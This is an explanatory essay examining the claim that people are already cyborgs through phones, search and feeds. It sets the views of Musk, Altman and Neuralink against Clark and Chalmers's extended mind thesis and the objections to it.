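# The claim that humans are already cyborgs through phones, search and algorithms

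## The claim and the people who make it

A cyborg is a being made of a living organism and technology working as one system. The word usually suggests someone with machinery in their body, but the claim that humans are already cyborgs applies it to people without implants. On this view, phones, search engines and social media feeds already work as parts of their users' minds, so the merger of human minds and digital systems into one working whole has begun. The best-known people to make the claim are Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Both use it to argue that humans would do best to merge with artificial intelligence.

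Musk was making the claim in public by June 2016, when he told the Code Conference that everybody is "already a cyborg", according to Business Insider India's *Elon Musk says humans are already cyborgs* (2016). Live Science's *Elon Musk Sees Brain-Computer Systems in Humans' Future* quotes his reasoning that emails and social media make up "a digital or partial version of yourself", while a computer and a phone confer "basically superpowers".

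Musk gave a fuller version the next year to the blogger Tim Urban, who interviewed him and the Neuralink team for the Wait But Why essay *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (2017). Musk thinks of the brain as having two layers, the limbic system, which produces urges and emotions, and the cortex, which does the reasoning. To these he adds a "digital tertiary layer" consisting of the phone, the laptop and everything that runs on them. He says one person with a laptop and a spreadsheet could outdo an Empire State Building full of people with calculators. He compares leaving the phone behind to "missing limb syndrome" and cites unnamed surveys about how long people would want to be without one. He finds the connection between people and their devices too limited, especially for output, saying it "all necks down to this tiny straw". In his account, output has worsened because people used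 to type with ten fingers and now mostly use two thumbs.

Urban adds his own argument that it shouldn't matter whether a tool sits in the throat or in the hand, because vocal cords, ears and phones all move thoughts from one brain to another. In his view, a person's capabilities make them a cyborg, whether those capabilities come from inside or outside the skull. This proves less than Urban wants, because a phone could match vocal cords in every respect and still be outside the mind. Vocal cords belong to a person and carry what the person thinks, but hardly anyone believes that they do any of the thinking.

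Altman's 2017 blog post *The Merge* discusses the same devices much less cheerfully. "I believe the merge has already started," he writes. His reasons are that phones tell people what to do and when, feeds determine how they feel, and "search engines decide what we think". He says that he has "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do", and that he was becoming badly addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. In a footnote, he adds that he remembers once having an attention span, and that he is angry and unhappy more often than he used to be.

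Many of the algorithms Altman has in mind are recommender systems, software that chooses and orders what a user sees. A social media platform has far more posts than anyone will read. For each candidate post, a typical system uses the past behaviour of this user and similar users to predict how likely this user is to click, reply or keep watching. It combines the predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top of the feed. The measured reactions, usually called engagement, become data for later predictions. If outrage draws replies, a system that ranks by predicted replies will promote it, even if nobody wrote a rule favouring outrage. Altman makes a similar point when he writes that the algorithms pursue the goals their creators set, but in ways that no human could work out.

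So Musk describes powers that people have gained, and Altman describes control that they have lost. Musk also complains that people send information to machines too slowly, while Altman is troubled by what machines send to people. A faster way of sending thoughts to a computer would not help someone who cannot stop scrolling. Their views do overlap, though. In an interview for *Axios on HBO*, which Axios' *Elon Musk* summarises, Musk warned that AI could refine propaganda by watching online reactions and adjusting the message within milliseconds. Altman, despite his unease, thinks a merge is "probably our best-case scenario".

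Neither man uses "cyborg", or the idea behind it, in the original sense. Clynes and Kline coined the word (a contraction of "cybernetic organism"; SF Encyclopedia, *Cyborgs*) in *Cyborgs and space* (1960) for an organism with built-in devices that regulate its body without the organism's attention. One of their first examples was a rat with a drug pump under its skin. They wanted astronauts to be free to explore and think instead of constantly checking their own life support, which would make a man "a slave to the machine". A phone that its owner checks all day takes up attention, which is nearly the reverse of what they intended.

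### Why the premise matters

Musk's larger argument, as he gave it to Urban, is roughly that AI will far surpass human intelligence, and that an AI separate from people is more likely to turn on them than one bound up with human will, as the cortex is with the limbic system. How closely the two can join depends on bandwidth, the amount of information a connection carries per second, and typing with two thumbs is too slow for an AI. People therefore need a much faster link before machines get too far ahead. Singer and Sagan (2017), in *Do You Want to Be a Cyborg?*, describe the choice Musk offers as one between enhancement and elimination by our own inventions. Musk was a little more modest when Urban pressed him, saying that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct".

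The faster link would be a brain-computer interface, a device that carries signals from the brain to a computer or from a computer to the brain. In *The Merge*, a 2026 cover story for *LIFE* magazine, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes how Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Electrodes on the threads pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons. A device about the size of a quarter sends these signals wirelessly to a computer, where software translates them into cursor movements, so Arbaugh can move the cursor by thinking of where it should go. Fortune reported that Musk also wants to send signals from the computer into the brain.

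A paralysed man has a clear reason to have such an operation, but a healthy person would be undergoing brain surgery for a speculative benefit. The cyborg premise makes that surgery easier to justify. If people have already begun to merge with machines, the implant widens an existing connection rather than turning them into something else. Urban argues explicitly that since we are cyborgs and will go on being cyborgs, it "probably makes sense to upgrade ourselves".

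Even if humans are already cyborgs, an implant could still be a new step in the respects that a cautious patient would care about. The owner of a phone can switch it off, leave it in a drawer or replace it next year, all without surgery. Urban himself worries that a hacker who got into an interface that writes to the brain could change someone's vote without the victim knowing. "Upgrade" is an even odder word for the implant by Altman's account, in which the existing connection is what does the damage. He favours merger for a different reason, arguing that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it would be better for humans and machines to be one team.

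### The claim in 2025 and 2026

Altman's more recent language is milder. On May 1, 2026, he posted that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) treats this as reassurance for a public frightened by layoffs and contrasts it with his 2017 post. Torres asks who would own the computers that run digital minds and who would get the chance to merge, and answers that the very rich would never let the masses join them. A further objection is that a mind uploaded to a computer would have no body and would be so unlike a biological human that it would count as a new species.

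Much of this concerns uploading. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love it, but he does not mention it in his post on merging, where he writes about electrodes in the brain and close friendships with chatbots. The question of ownership arises much sooner than Torres suggests, though. Companies already own the feeds and the search engines, so if these are parts of people's minds, companies own parts of people's minds. Musk has said he hopes that anyone who wants an AI extension can have one, so that neither governments nor large corporations monopolise the technology. But in the version he described to Urban, the AI would run in the cloud, on computers that somebody owns.

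Vance's report poses a different problem for the claim. It calls Arbaugh "the closest thing we have to a cyborg", which makes little sense if every phone owner is already one. Vance contrasts people who talk to AI through chat windows with Arbaugh, who would have it fused into his brain, and mentions "the Merge", Silicon Valley's name for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. He thus treats the merger as a future event and the skull as the boundary between human and machine, while Musk and Urban say there is no boundary there.

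Neuralink's latest demonstration gives some support to both pictures. According to a Russian-language report, *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), the company's engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a man with ALS who can no longer move or speak. He thinks "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and the AI agent Grok carries it out on his computer. The implant can also feed a synthetic voice into an iPhone call. In a separate result, one trial participant produced 75 English words a minute in the first week of use, with an error rate of 5.8%. The brain, implant, AI and phone work together as one system, and the implant is also a new way to operate devices that other people operate by hand. But the demonstration restores abilities the man lost to illness, so it does not show what the same hardware would add for someone who can already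 talk and type.

There are still very few such users. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Wants To Make Neuralink Surgeries Fully Automated This 2026* (2026) reports 12 worldwide in September 2025, though Musk had earlier suggested there would be more than 1,000 by 2026. In a post on December 31, 2025, reprinted in Russian in Kommersant's *Киборги уже существуют*, he promised large-scale production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026. In 2017 he had told Urban that people with no disability would be able to use the technology in about eight to ten years, or between about 2025 and 2027. RBC-Ukraine's account of the Grok demonstration, *Управління iPhone силою думки*, notes that the implants are still research devices, and that neither the US Food and Drug Administration nor any other regulator has approved them.

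In an interview for Nautilus' *Our Messy Cyborg Past and Future* (2026), the historian Mike Jay distinguishes Neuralink's actual work from Musk's "sales pitch" of chips and superintelligence for all. He says the company is making sophisticated medical technology for probably quite a small number of severely disabled people. The distinction is useful, but Neuralink does not intend to limit itself to medicine, and Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* objects to its wish to expand its market beyond people with disabilities.

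### Four claims in one

"We are already cyborgs" combines four claims. A person could accept any one of them and doubt the rest, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. The devices are parts of the mind. Everyone agrees that people consult their phones all day, and the disagreement is over what this amounts to, so observation alone cannot settle it. It takes an argument about where a mind stops, and the main candidate is the extended mind thesis, the view that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind when they play the right role. One then has to ask whether an ordinary phone or feed plays that role, or whether it only helps from outside, as a good library does.

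2. Merger comes in degrees. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay of 2024, calls the process "a complex spectrum" that perhaps began even before writing, and offers as a recent example earphones that filter the wearer's surroundings in real time. There is a risk of triviality in this, because if every tool since the stylus counts as merger, the word tells us nothing in particular about implants. The claim gains content if something measurable rises along the scale. Memory experiments can show whether people retain less when a device will hold the information for them, and trials that take the phone away can show whether its absence resembles a lost limb or a lost convenience.

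3. Bandwidth is the main thing still missing. Closer merger is "mostly about the bandwidth", Musk said in Dubai in 2017, in a speech that Dezeen reported, and HotHardware's *Elon Musk Wants Humans To Embrace Cybernetic Borg Implants* has him setting a computer's trillion bits per second against a phone typist's ten. This is the easiest of the four to test with numbers. The comparison that matters, however, is with the rate at which a person produces thoughts worth sending, since a wider straw is no use if there is little more to drink. Urban cites a graph that puts thinking at 30 bits per second. If that is anywhere near right, the gap an implant could close is tiny beside the one Musk describes.

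4. Feeds show an early merger going badly. This contains two assertions, that feeds harm their users and that the harm comes from merger. The second does not follow from the first, since a slot machine can hold a person for hours without becoming part of anyone's mind. As for the harm, Altman's account of his own habits is sincere as far as anyone can tell, but he is one man, and he has no second Altman without a feed to compare himself with. Theoretical models can show how a system that ranks by engagement might come to steer its users. To find out whether real feeds do so, researchers have to change the feed for a random group of users, for instance to a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no ranking by predicted engagement. They can then compare that group's mood, opinions and time online with those of people whose feed stayed as it was.

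## The argument that a phone can be part of a mind

Anyone who says that phones are already parts of people's minds needs a reason to think that the mind can extend beyond the skull. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, gave the reason that philosophers still argue about. Because Andy Clark and David Chalmers wrote the paper in 1995, its examples are notebooks, Filofaxes and pocket calculators. They were colleagues at Washington University in St Louis at the time, and they say in a footnote that they are listed in order of how strongly they believe the thesis, with Clark first.

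### Three ways to rotate a shape

Their first example is the computer game Tetris, in which the player turns falling shapes to fit the gaps below. One player imagines turning the shape. Another can do that or press a button that turns the image on the screen. A third, in a "cyberpunk future", can either imagine turning the shape or use a neural implant that turns it as fast as the computer would.

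The implant is fictional, but real players do choose between rotating a shape in their heads and pressing a button to rotate it. Clark and Chalmers cite a 1994 study by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that turning a shape 90 degrees by button takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Kirsh and Maglio also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. They call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make a mental task easier. Pouring cement into a hole in a dam is a merely pragmatic action, because its only purpose is to fill the hole.

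The argument's first premise is that turning a shape in imagination is thinking. Using the implant is thinking too, because the implant does the same job in the same place. The button has the same computational role as the implant and differs only in being outside the body. Treating this difference as decisive assumes the point in dispute, that minds stop at the skin. The conclusion is that a player who presses the button to see whether a shape fits is doing part of the thinking on the screen.

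The argument depends on accepting that the implant counts as part of the player's mind. Someone who regards it as a gadget inside the head has no reason to accept that the button counts either. The timings explain why players use the button, but the argument would work equally well with a slow one. Clark and Chalmers treat the implant as the easy case and use it to win acceptance for the tool outside the head. Musk and Urban reason in the opposite direction, from the phone that people already have to the implant that they might get.

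"The Extended Mind" generalises from Tetris to the parity principle, which holds that if a part of the world works as a process we would readily call cognitive "were it done in the head", then it is part of the cognitive process. The test is to imagine the outside process happening in the head and ask whether we would call it cognitive there. Long multiplication on paper passes easily, because someone who wrote the intermediate results on an imagined page and read them back would be calculating.

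One objection is that people can leave the paper at home, but they always have their brains with them. Clark and Chalmers agree that an outside resource has to be reliably available when its user needs it, but they say the brain isn't perfectly reliable either, because people lose some of their capacities when they sleep or drink. They also ask, "What if people always carried a pocket calculator", which most people now do because their phones include one.

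### Otto's notebook

Rotating a shape takes a second at most. To extend the argument from brief processes like this to lasting states such as beliefs, the paper describes two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, where he writes down what he learns and looks up what he needs. He looks up the museum, finds that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there.

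Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Philosophers call this a standing belief, one that stays in memory, outside consciousness, until it is needed. Nearly everything a person knows is stored this way at any given moment. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also had his belief before he opened the notebook, because the entry did for him what memory did for Inga. Together with his wish to see the exhibition, the belief explains why he walked where he did. They reject the alternative explanation that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address. Because he relies on the notebook all day, every explanation of his behaviour would then need an extra step about it, which they find as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

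In a variation of the example, Twin Otto is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but some time ago he wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks there. If the two men believe different things even though their brains are the same, part of the belief must be in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers then look for a difference between Otto and Inga that might matter. Somebody could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto has to read his entry, but the Terminator also reads his memories off a display, and they still seem to be memories. A belief would also still be a belief if the link to one's memory were slow. Chalmers has since come to think that opponents' best reason to resist the argument is Otto's need to look and to write.

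"The Extended Mind" argues that people *ought* to use the word "believe" in a way that covers Otto, because the wider notion explains more. It does not claim to describe how people actually use the word. The thesis is partly a proposal about how to classify things, so no brain scan could refute it, and a person who sees no benefit in the wider notion can reject it without getting any fact about Otto wrong.

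What qualifies the notebook is how Otto uses it, and the paper lists four features of that use:

1. It is constantly used. Where its information would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
2. It is easily available. He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there, meaning that he accepts it at once as true.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

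Clark and Chalmers call the fourth condition arguable, since people may pick up beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They regard the other three as crucial. The fewer conditions a case meets, the less clearly the word "belief" applies, and some intermediate cases may have no definite answer.

"Constantly used" has a narrower meaning in the paper than in complaints about phones. A man who scrolls for four hours a day may never consult his feed when making a decision. But if he never calls anyone without checking his contacts, he constantly uses them in the paper's sense, even if he opens them for only ten seconds a week.

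### How much of the mind extends

The paper makes three claims, each going further than the last. The first is that a process of thinking, such as fitting a shape, can take place partly outside the brain. Clark and Chalmers acknowledge that a person could accept this and still hold that beliefs, desires and emotions are all in the brain. The second claim is that beliefs can also be outside the brain, and it depends on the Otto example and the four conditions. The third is about the self. Standing beliefs are part of what makes Otto who he is, so if some of them are in the notebook, Otto himself is a system made of an organism and a notebook.

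That last claim comes closest to calling him a cyborg, and it is also the least secure. Someone could grant that Otto believes what his notebook says and still doubt that all his beliefs are part of who he is. His belief about a museum's address, for example, doesn't seem to be. The claim also has moral consequences. In an interview, Kuhn and Chalmers's *What is Extended Mind?* (2018), Chalmers suggests that taking someone's phone may be closer to assault than to theft, and that exams should perhaps test the person together with the phone.

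None of the three claims is that consciousness extends beyond the head. The paper allows that experiences may depend entirely on what happens inside the head, and points out that much of what people call cognition, such as retrieving a memory, is unconscious. When Kuhn objects that a phone isn't literally part of his consciousness, Chalmers agrees completely. He places the phone in the large background of things a person knows without currently thinking of them.

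In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers tries to explain why consciousness does not extend into objects like notebooks even if cognition does. He proposes that information must be directly available for controlling thought and action to be conscious. A notebook entry is available only indirectly, because it has to pass through the eye and visual cortex before it can guide anything. A standing belief only has to be able to reach consciousness when needed. He offers this as a reasonable explanation, not a proof. It limits what "merger" with a phone can mean. Even if the argument that a phone can be part of a mind succeeds completely, the phone takes over some of the work of memory and calculation without extending the user's experience into the device.

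### Born to use tools

Clark's book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) adds an explanation of why humans take to tools so readily. He had sketched it earlier in *Natural Born Cyborgs?* (2000), where he writes that he has no implants and doesn't even wear glasses, yet is "slowly becoming more and more a Cyborg". He argues that brains are good at completing patterns, such as recalling the rest of a song from its first bars, but bad at long chains of logical steps, and that tools turn the second kind of task into the first. Few people can multiply 667 by 999 in their heads, but with a pencil they only have to know 9 times 7, write down the result, go on to 9 times 6, and so on.

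Clark also thinks that tools shape the brain that uses them. He draws on researchers who hold that the cortex builds new circuitry in response to experience, especially during the long human childhood. On this view, a child who grows up with writing and numerals develops a brain that fits them. He admits that it is largely unresolved what small biological difference started this process in humans and in no other species. The account is plausible, but it does not settle whether a pencil is part of the mind, because someone who considers the pencil only an external aid can accept all of it.

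The book also distinguishes two kinds of technology, in a passage from its second chapter that Simms (2017) quotes in a course handout. A transparent technology fits its user's life and abilities so well that it becomes "almost invisible in use", while an opaque one "keeps tripping the user up" and so remains the focus of attention. A wristwatch is transparent. In Clark's example, which the philosopher Neil Levy retells in a 2003 review, *Natural-Born Cybogs* [sic], a stranger asks whether you know the time, and you say yes before you look at your wrist. Clark thinks the answer is literally true, because you can get the information so quickly and easily.

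Bookshare quotes Clark as calling cell phones "a prime, if entry-level cyborg technology". By his own standard, however, a phone is transparent when its owner taps a name to make a call but opaque when it interrupts her with notifications. This standard puts Clark closer than Musk to Clynes and Kline, who wanted devices that left the astronaut's attention free.

Clark's book gives people no particular reason to want an implant. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, Clark writes that human intelligence "does not depend on physical wire-and-implant mergers" so much as on openness to exchanging information with tools. He dates the first mergers to the beginnings of speech and considers talk of a "post-human" future a mistake. Levy accepts that we are cyborgs in this sense, but he objects when Clark infers that we have nothing to fear from new technologies. Levy says that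 even natural-born cyborgs have to judge each new device on its merits. His point applies equally to Urban's argument that we might as well upgrade ourselves.

### From the notebook to the iPhone

Chalmers made the phone the leading example. In November 2007, a month after buying an iPhone, he wrote the foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* (2008). The phone stored the numbers and addresses that he used to memorise. He wrote that it also held some of his desires, in a memo of his favourite dishes at a local restaurant. He used it to work out tips, plan with its calendar, settle arguments through Google and daydream. His friends joked that he should have it implanted in his brain. Chalmers replied that, if Clark was right, the iPhone was "part of my mind already" and an implant would only speed up the processing and free his hands.

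This is the cyborg premise, with an argument to support it, nine years before Musk presented it at the Code Conference. A few lines later, Chalmers wrote a little more carefully that *parts* of the phone had become parts of him. In *A piece of iMe*, Chalmers (2008) said more bluntly that the phone "isn't just a tool for my cognition, it's part of my cognition".

Some items on Chalmers's list have a stronger claim to being part of his mind than others. The phone numbers closely match Otto's notebook, since Chalmers presumably saved them himself, used them whenever he needed them and never doubted them. Using Google in an argument matches less well, because people search when they disagree or don't know, whereas Otto, by hypothesis, already has his belief before he looks.

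The suggestion that an implant would merely be a faster phone also fits badly with what Chalmers wrote later. He discusses Diva, a patient imagined by Clark, who loses the ability to do simple division after minor brain damage and regains it when an external silicon circuit takes over the work of the damaged part. Even the thesis's most persistent opponents accept that Diva's circuit is part of her thinking. Chalmers therefore restates the thesis to cover only things a person deals with through perception and action, as Otto does when he looks at his notebook and writes in it. A circuit wired to the brain falls outside the restated thesis, and he suspects that brain-computer interfaces do too. If so, counting a phone as part of the mind is more controversial than counting an implant, and moving from a phone to an implant changes the kind of connection as well as its speed.

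Neuralink's current device falls somewhere in between. Arbaugh's implant reads his intended movements directly from his motor cortex, but he still watches the cursor on a screen. The implant replaces his hand in controlling the cursor, whereas Diva's circuit does part of her arithmetic.

### From the phone to the chatbot

Clark applies his view to generative AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), published in *Nature Communications*. He argues that it is our basic nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that draw on non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we think about both the threats and the promises of AI. His claim about human nature can be true even if no existing chatbot meets the four conditions.

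The comparison with Otto fits chatbots less well, because his notebook returns what he put into it, while a chatbot composes sentences that its user has never seen and may not have been able to write. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) treats this as a new challenge for theories of extended cognition and proposes a separate category, "midtended" cognition. The paper also considers risks, including creative atrophy and alienation.

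In their 1998 paper, Clark and Chalmers nevertheless see no reason in principle why some of a person's beliefs could not be stored in another person, given enough trust, reliance and access. They mention a secretary, an accountant, and the waiter at a favourite restaurant who knows what the person likes to eat. A chatbot that remembers its user's allergies when planning a meal is somewhat like the waiter.

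### Scoring what is on a phone

A phone holds very different things, so it makes little sense to ask whether the phone as a whole meets the four conditions. The table below scores six of those things for an ordinary adult user. The scores are judgements, and several would change for a particular person.

| | Constantly used | Easily available | Automatically endorsed | Endorsed in the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
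| Contacts list | Yes. Few people ring a friend without it. | Yes. It opens in seconds, even offline. | Yes. Hardly anyone checks a friend's number before ringing. | Yes. The owner saved the number as the right one. |
| Personal note, such as a door code | Partly. People forget that they wrote it, and guess. | Yes, if they remember what to search for. | Yes. They take their own word for it. | Yes. They wrote it down because they believed it. |
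| Map app | Partly. Drivers use it in strange towns and ignore it on the way to work. | Yes, while battery and signal last. | Partly. They follow most turns but overrule it at a closed road. | No for a new route, yes for saved places such as home. |
| Web search | Partly. People look up some things and let many questions go. | Yes. A search takes seconds. | Partly. They accept opening hours at once and may doubt medical advice. | No. Most of what they find is new to them. |
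| Social feed | No. They open it often, but seldom to settle what to do. | Partly. The feed opens at once, but last week's post is hard to find. | No. They dispute or ignore much of what they see. | No. The software mostly picks posts they have not seen. |
| Chatbot with memory | Partly. Some people consult it on most tasks, others now and then. | Partly. It replies quickly, but may not bring up the stored detail. | Partly. Fluent answers invite belief, and known errors invite checking. | Partly. Yes for facts the user supplied, no for answers it composes. |

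A phone's contacts list works like Otto's notebook, so anyone who accepts that the notebook is part of Otto's mind should accept that the contacts list can be part of its owner's. Personal notes on a phone fit the argument nearly as well, but people forget what they have written down, so they often act without looking, which Otto rarely does.

Philosophers disagree about whether a map app can be part of the mind. *Mind my extended mind*, a Cardiff University blog post, lists a smartphone's satnav among plausible mind extensions. *Taking iPhone Seriously*, a chapter written in response to Chalmers, uses GPS as a test case and argues that the conditions for counting a phone as part of the mind conflict with the responsibilities that come with everyday activities. The app comes closest to being part of the mind for drivers who automatically endorse every instruction, but they also use it worst,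 because they would sooner or later follow an instruction into a flooded road.

Another argument for the map app is that finding a route is a process, so the parity principle applies to it directly, whereas the four conditions are tests for beliefs. If someone worked out the quickest way across town in her head, we would certainly call it thinking. But a Tetris player repeatedly turns the shape, looks at it and judges the fit, and each turn informs the next judgement. A driver who types in a destination and receives a finished route is doing something more like asking a passenger who knows the town.

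The case for counting a chatbot as part of a user's mind depends on which part of the chatbot is meant. A fact that the user told it to keep, such as a child's shoe size, is close to a personal note. Some chatbots also save details automatically from conversation, and a user who never reads those entries has never endorsed them. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, but leave the question open. The case is weakest for answers the chatbot composes, because the user could not have believed them before they existed.

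### Search and the three provisos

Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts" as a store of a person's beliefs, unless the person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. They were more hopeful about certain files on a user's own computer. Popular accounts have not always kept this distinction. The subtitle of Zimmer's *How Google Is Making Us Smarter* (2009) called the Internet "our giant 'extended mind'".

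In 1998, going online usually meant sitting down at a desk. Reliance that was unusual then is ordinary now, at least in countries where people bank, travel and work through their phones. Skill is also less of an obstacle, since searching by voice takes hardly any. According to Chalmers, his colleague Ned Block likes to say that the thesis was false when it was written and has become true with smartphones. In New Philosopher's *superhero of the mind*, Chalmers himself said that we may be entering an era in which the thesis "becomes truer for all of us in everyday life".

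Trust is much less certain. People treat a shop's opening hours very differently from a stranger's theory about vaccines, even when both come from the same search box. Chatbots may be making people more trusting in general. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition*, a 2026 paper, warns that users may accept AI answers without enough checking because they are fluent and seem plausible, but the warning doesn't include an estimate of how many users do this. Requiring trust also leads to the same awkward result as in the case of the driver and the flooded road, that gullible users have extended their minds to the web and careful ones have not.

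It seems absurd that someone already believes every page she could find, even if she relies on her phone, searches skilfully and trusts the results. Chalmers replies that we can count as her beliefs only what she endorses when she retrieves it, and perhaps only what she endorsed in the past. He would happily accept any surprising beliefs that remain. The first restriction excludes little for a very trusting user, because she would endorse almost anything near the top of the results. Only past endorsement, the condition that Clark and Chalmers were least sure of, prevents the rest of the web from counting as part of her mind.

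The way people ordinarily talk suggests that the web is not part of the mind. A woman asked whether she has her sister's number says yes and reaches for her phone, but when asked for the capital of Burkina Faso, she says, "I don't know, let me look it up." The paper treats being ready to say "I don't know" as a sign that the information is not clearly part of one's beliefs. However, a web page that she saved after reading it and consults regularly works much like a note.

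### Feeds and their algorithms

The feed does worst in the table, and its number of daily users doesn't change that. Other parts of the theory give it a little more support. In the foreword to Clark's book, Chalmers suggests that a person might have "something akin to an extended mood" when their environment is always nudging them towards happiness or sadness. This sounds like Altman's complaint that feeds determine how people feel. But a grey winter or a bad-tempered boss also nudges people constantly, and few would call either part of anyone's mind. Chalmers says only "perhaps", and "The Extended Mind" (1998) argues for extended beliefs and processes, not moods.

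One could also apply the parity principle to the ranking itself. If a process in my head chose what I noticed next, it would count as attention, even if it chose badly and I resented it. A craving is part of my mind even though I would rather not have it. So working against its user's wishes does not by itself exclude a feed from the user's mind. But a ranking system mostly predicts how a great many users will react to a great many posts, for purposes a company has set. If such a process went on in my head, I doubt anyone would call all of it *my* attention.

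Clark holds that human cognition remains centred on the organism, even when it extends beyond it. *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, a review of the field, quotes him on this and then explores the reverse, "human-extended machine cognition", in which a machine is at the centre and people supply some of its parts. A feed fits that description fairly well, since it cannot rank anything without its users' clicks and viewing time. If this counts as a merger, the user has become part of the feed's machinery rather than the feed becoming part of the user's mind.

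The argument thus supports only part of Musk's claim. His "digital tertiary layer" includes the whole phone, while Clark and Chalmers give grounds for including only the contacts, the notes, a few saved pages and places, and any facts a person has deliberately stored with a chatbot. Some interactive work on a screen may count as extended processing while it lasts. Search as most people use it does not qualify, because it tells them things they do not yet believe. The argument gives almost no support for counting the algorithms that worry Altman as part of the mind, and they could do the same harm without being part of it.

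## Objections that the phone is only a tool or a support

A person can accept every fact about Otto and his notebook and still deny that the notebook is part of his mind. On this view, the notebook is a good tool that Otto uses because his memory is damaged, and a phone is an even better tool that most owners use with a healthy memory. Philosophers have defended this view in several ways, and some of their arguments are much stronger against counting a map app as part of the mind than against counting a contacts list.

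### The pencil and the mathematician

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010) with a joke that asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. Clark, they say, would have to answer that it was coupled to the mathematician, or causally connected in the right way. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy: inferring that a thing is part of a mind because it is closely connected to one. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are closely connected to the muscle, but they aren't part of it. Adams and Aizawa think that a notebook someone always carries and completely trusts is likewise connected to the person's mind but not part of it.

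Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) with a parallel joke, in which a neuron thinks there is a spiral pattern because it is coupled to a monkey. No single neuron thinks, but neurons are still parts of a system that does, so the pencil's inability to add doesn't rule it out as part of a system that can. Clark also denies that coupling alone is enough. He and Chalmers proposed their four conditions to separate what a mind incorporates from what it merely uses.

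This seems a good defence of Clark, but it doesn't help people who argue from heavy use alone. Musk's comparison of a forgotten phone to a missing limb shows at most that people depend on their phones, as they also depend on their glasses, cars and spouses.

Adams and Aizawa's second argument is about meaning. A shopping list means milk and eggs only because people have agreed on what the words stand for, whereas a thought about milk needs no such agreement. Philosophers say that the list has derived content and the thought has underived content. Adams and Aizawa hold that a process with no underived content cannot be cognitive. Jerry Fodor made a similar point about Chalmers's iPhone in his review of Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* for the London Review of Books. Otto's entries mean something because Otto meant something when he wrote them, and the same is true of a number saved on a phone.

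Clark's *Memento's Revenge* replies to an earlier version of the argument with two examples. In the first, someone solves a problem by imagining overlapping circles that stand for sets. The meaning of the overlap is a convention, but imagining the circles is clearly thinking. Adams and Aizawa reasonably reply that convention explains what circles on paper mean, and may explain how people came to imagine them, but it doesn't follow that the mental image gets its meaning by convention. Nobody could picture a car before someone invented cars, but that doesn't make the meaning of the mental picture a convention.

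In Clark's other example, which is harder to dismiss, Martians' brains store pictures of printed text that they can later call up and read. The pictures contain only conventional writing, yet they seem to be part of the Martians' memory. Some people with exceptional memories do something similar when they recall a passage by picturing the page. If writing stored in a head can be part of a memory, then derived content does not disqualify Otto's notebook. The objection therefore does not rule out a contacts list either, at least for anyone who shares Clark's intuition about the Martians.

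Adams and Aizawa also appeal to evidence about how brains and devices work. They accept that minds could in principle extend beyond the brain, but claim that, as things stand, they do not. In 2010 they could argue that mobile phones and computers were unable to process language or recognise faces in varied conditions, as brains can. Phones now do both, though perhaps by quite different steps from a brain. The objection could therefore still be right, but these examples no longer support it as well as they did.

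### A simpler account of Otto

In 2004 the philosopher Robert Rupert argued that the facts about Otto do not require an extended mind, because a mind inside the head can rely heavily on things outside it. This view is usually called embedded cognition. On this account, Otto believes that his notebook contains addresses, looks one up, forms a belief about where the museum is, and walks there. This explains everything he does without changing the meaning of "belief". *Taking iPhone Seriously*, by Isaac Record and Boaz Miller, reports a related argument from John Preston, who thinks that calling the notebook a tool is explanation enough. Preston also asks whether the notebook has cured Otto's Alzheimer's disease if it has given him back his memory.

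Clark and Chalmers dismiss this kind of account as needlessly complicated. Fodor replies that Otto's case differs from Inga's. Otto has to consult his notebook, so the explanation of his walk needs an extra step, whereas Inga just remembers the address. If she had to consult her memory in the same sense, she would first have to remember that she remembered the address, and before that remember remembering it, and so on without end.

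In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler considers Twin Otto, whose notebook has the wrong address. If Twin Otto misread his own "51st" as "53rd", he would walk to the right place despite the wrong entry. Gertler argues that the belief Twin Otto forms on reading sends him there, and that the notebook matters only because it usually produces that belief.

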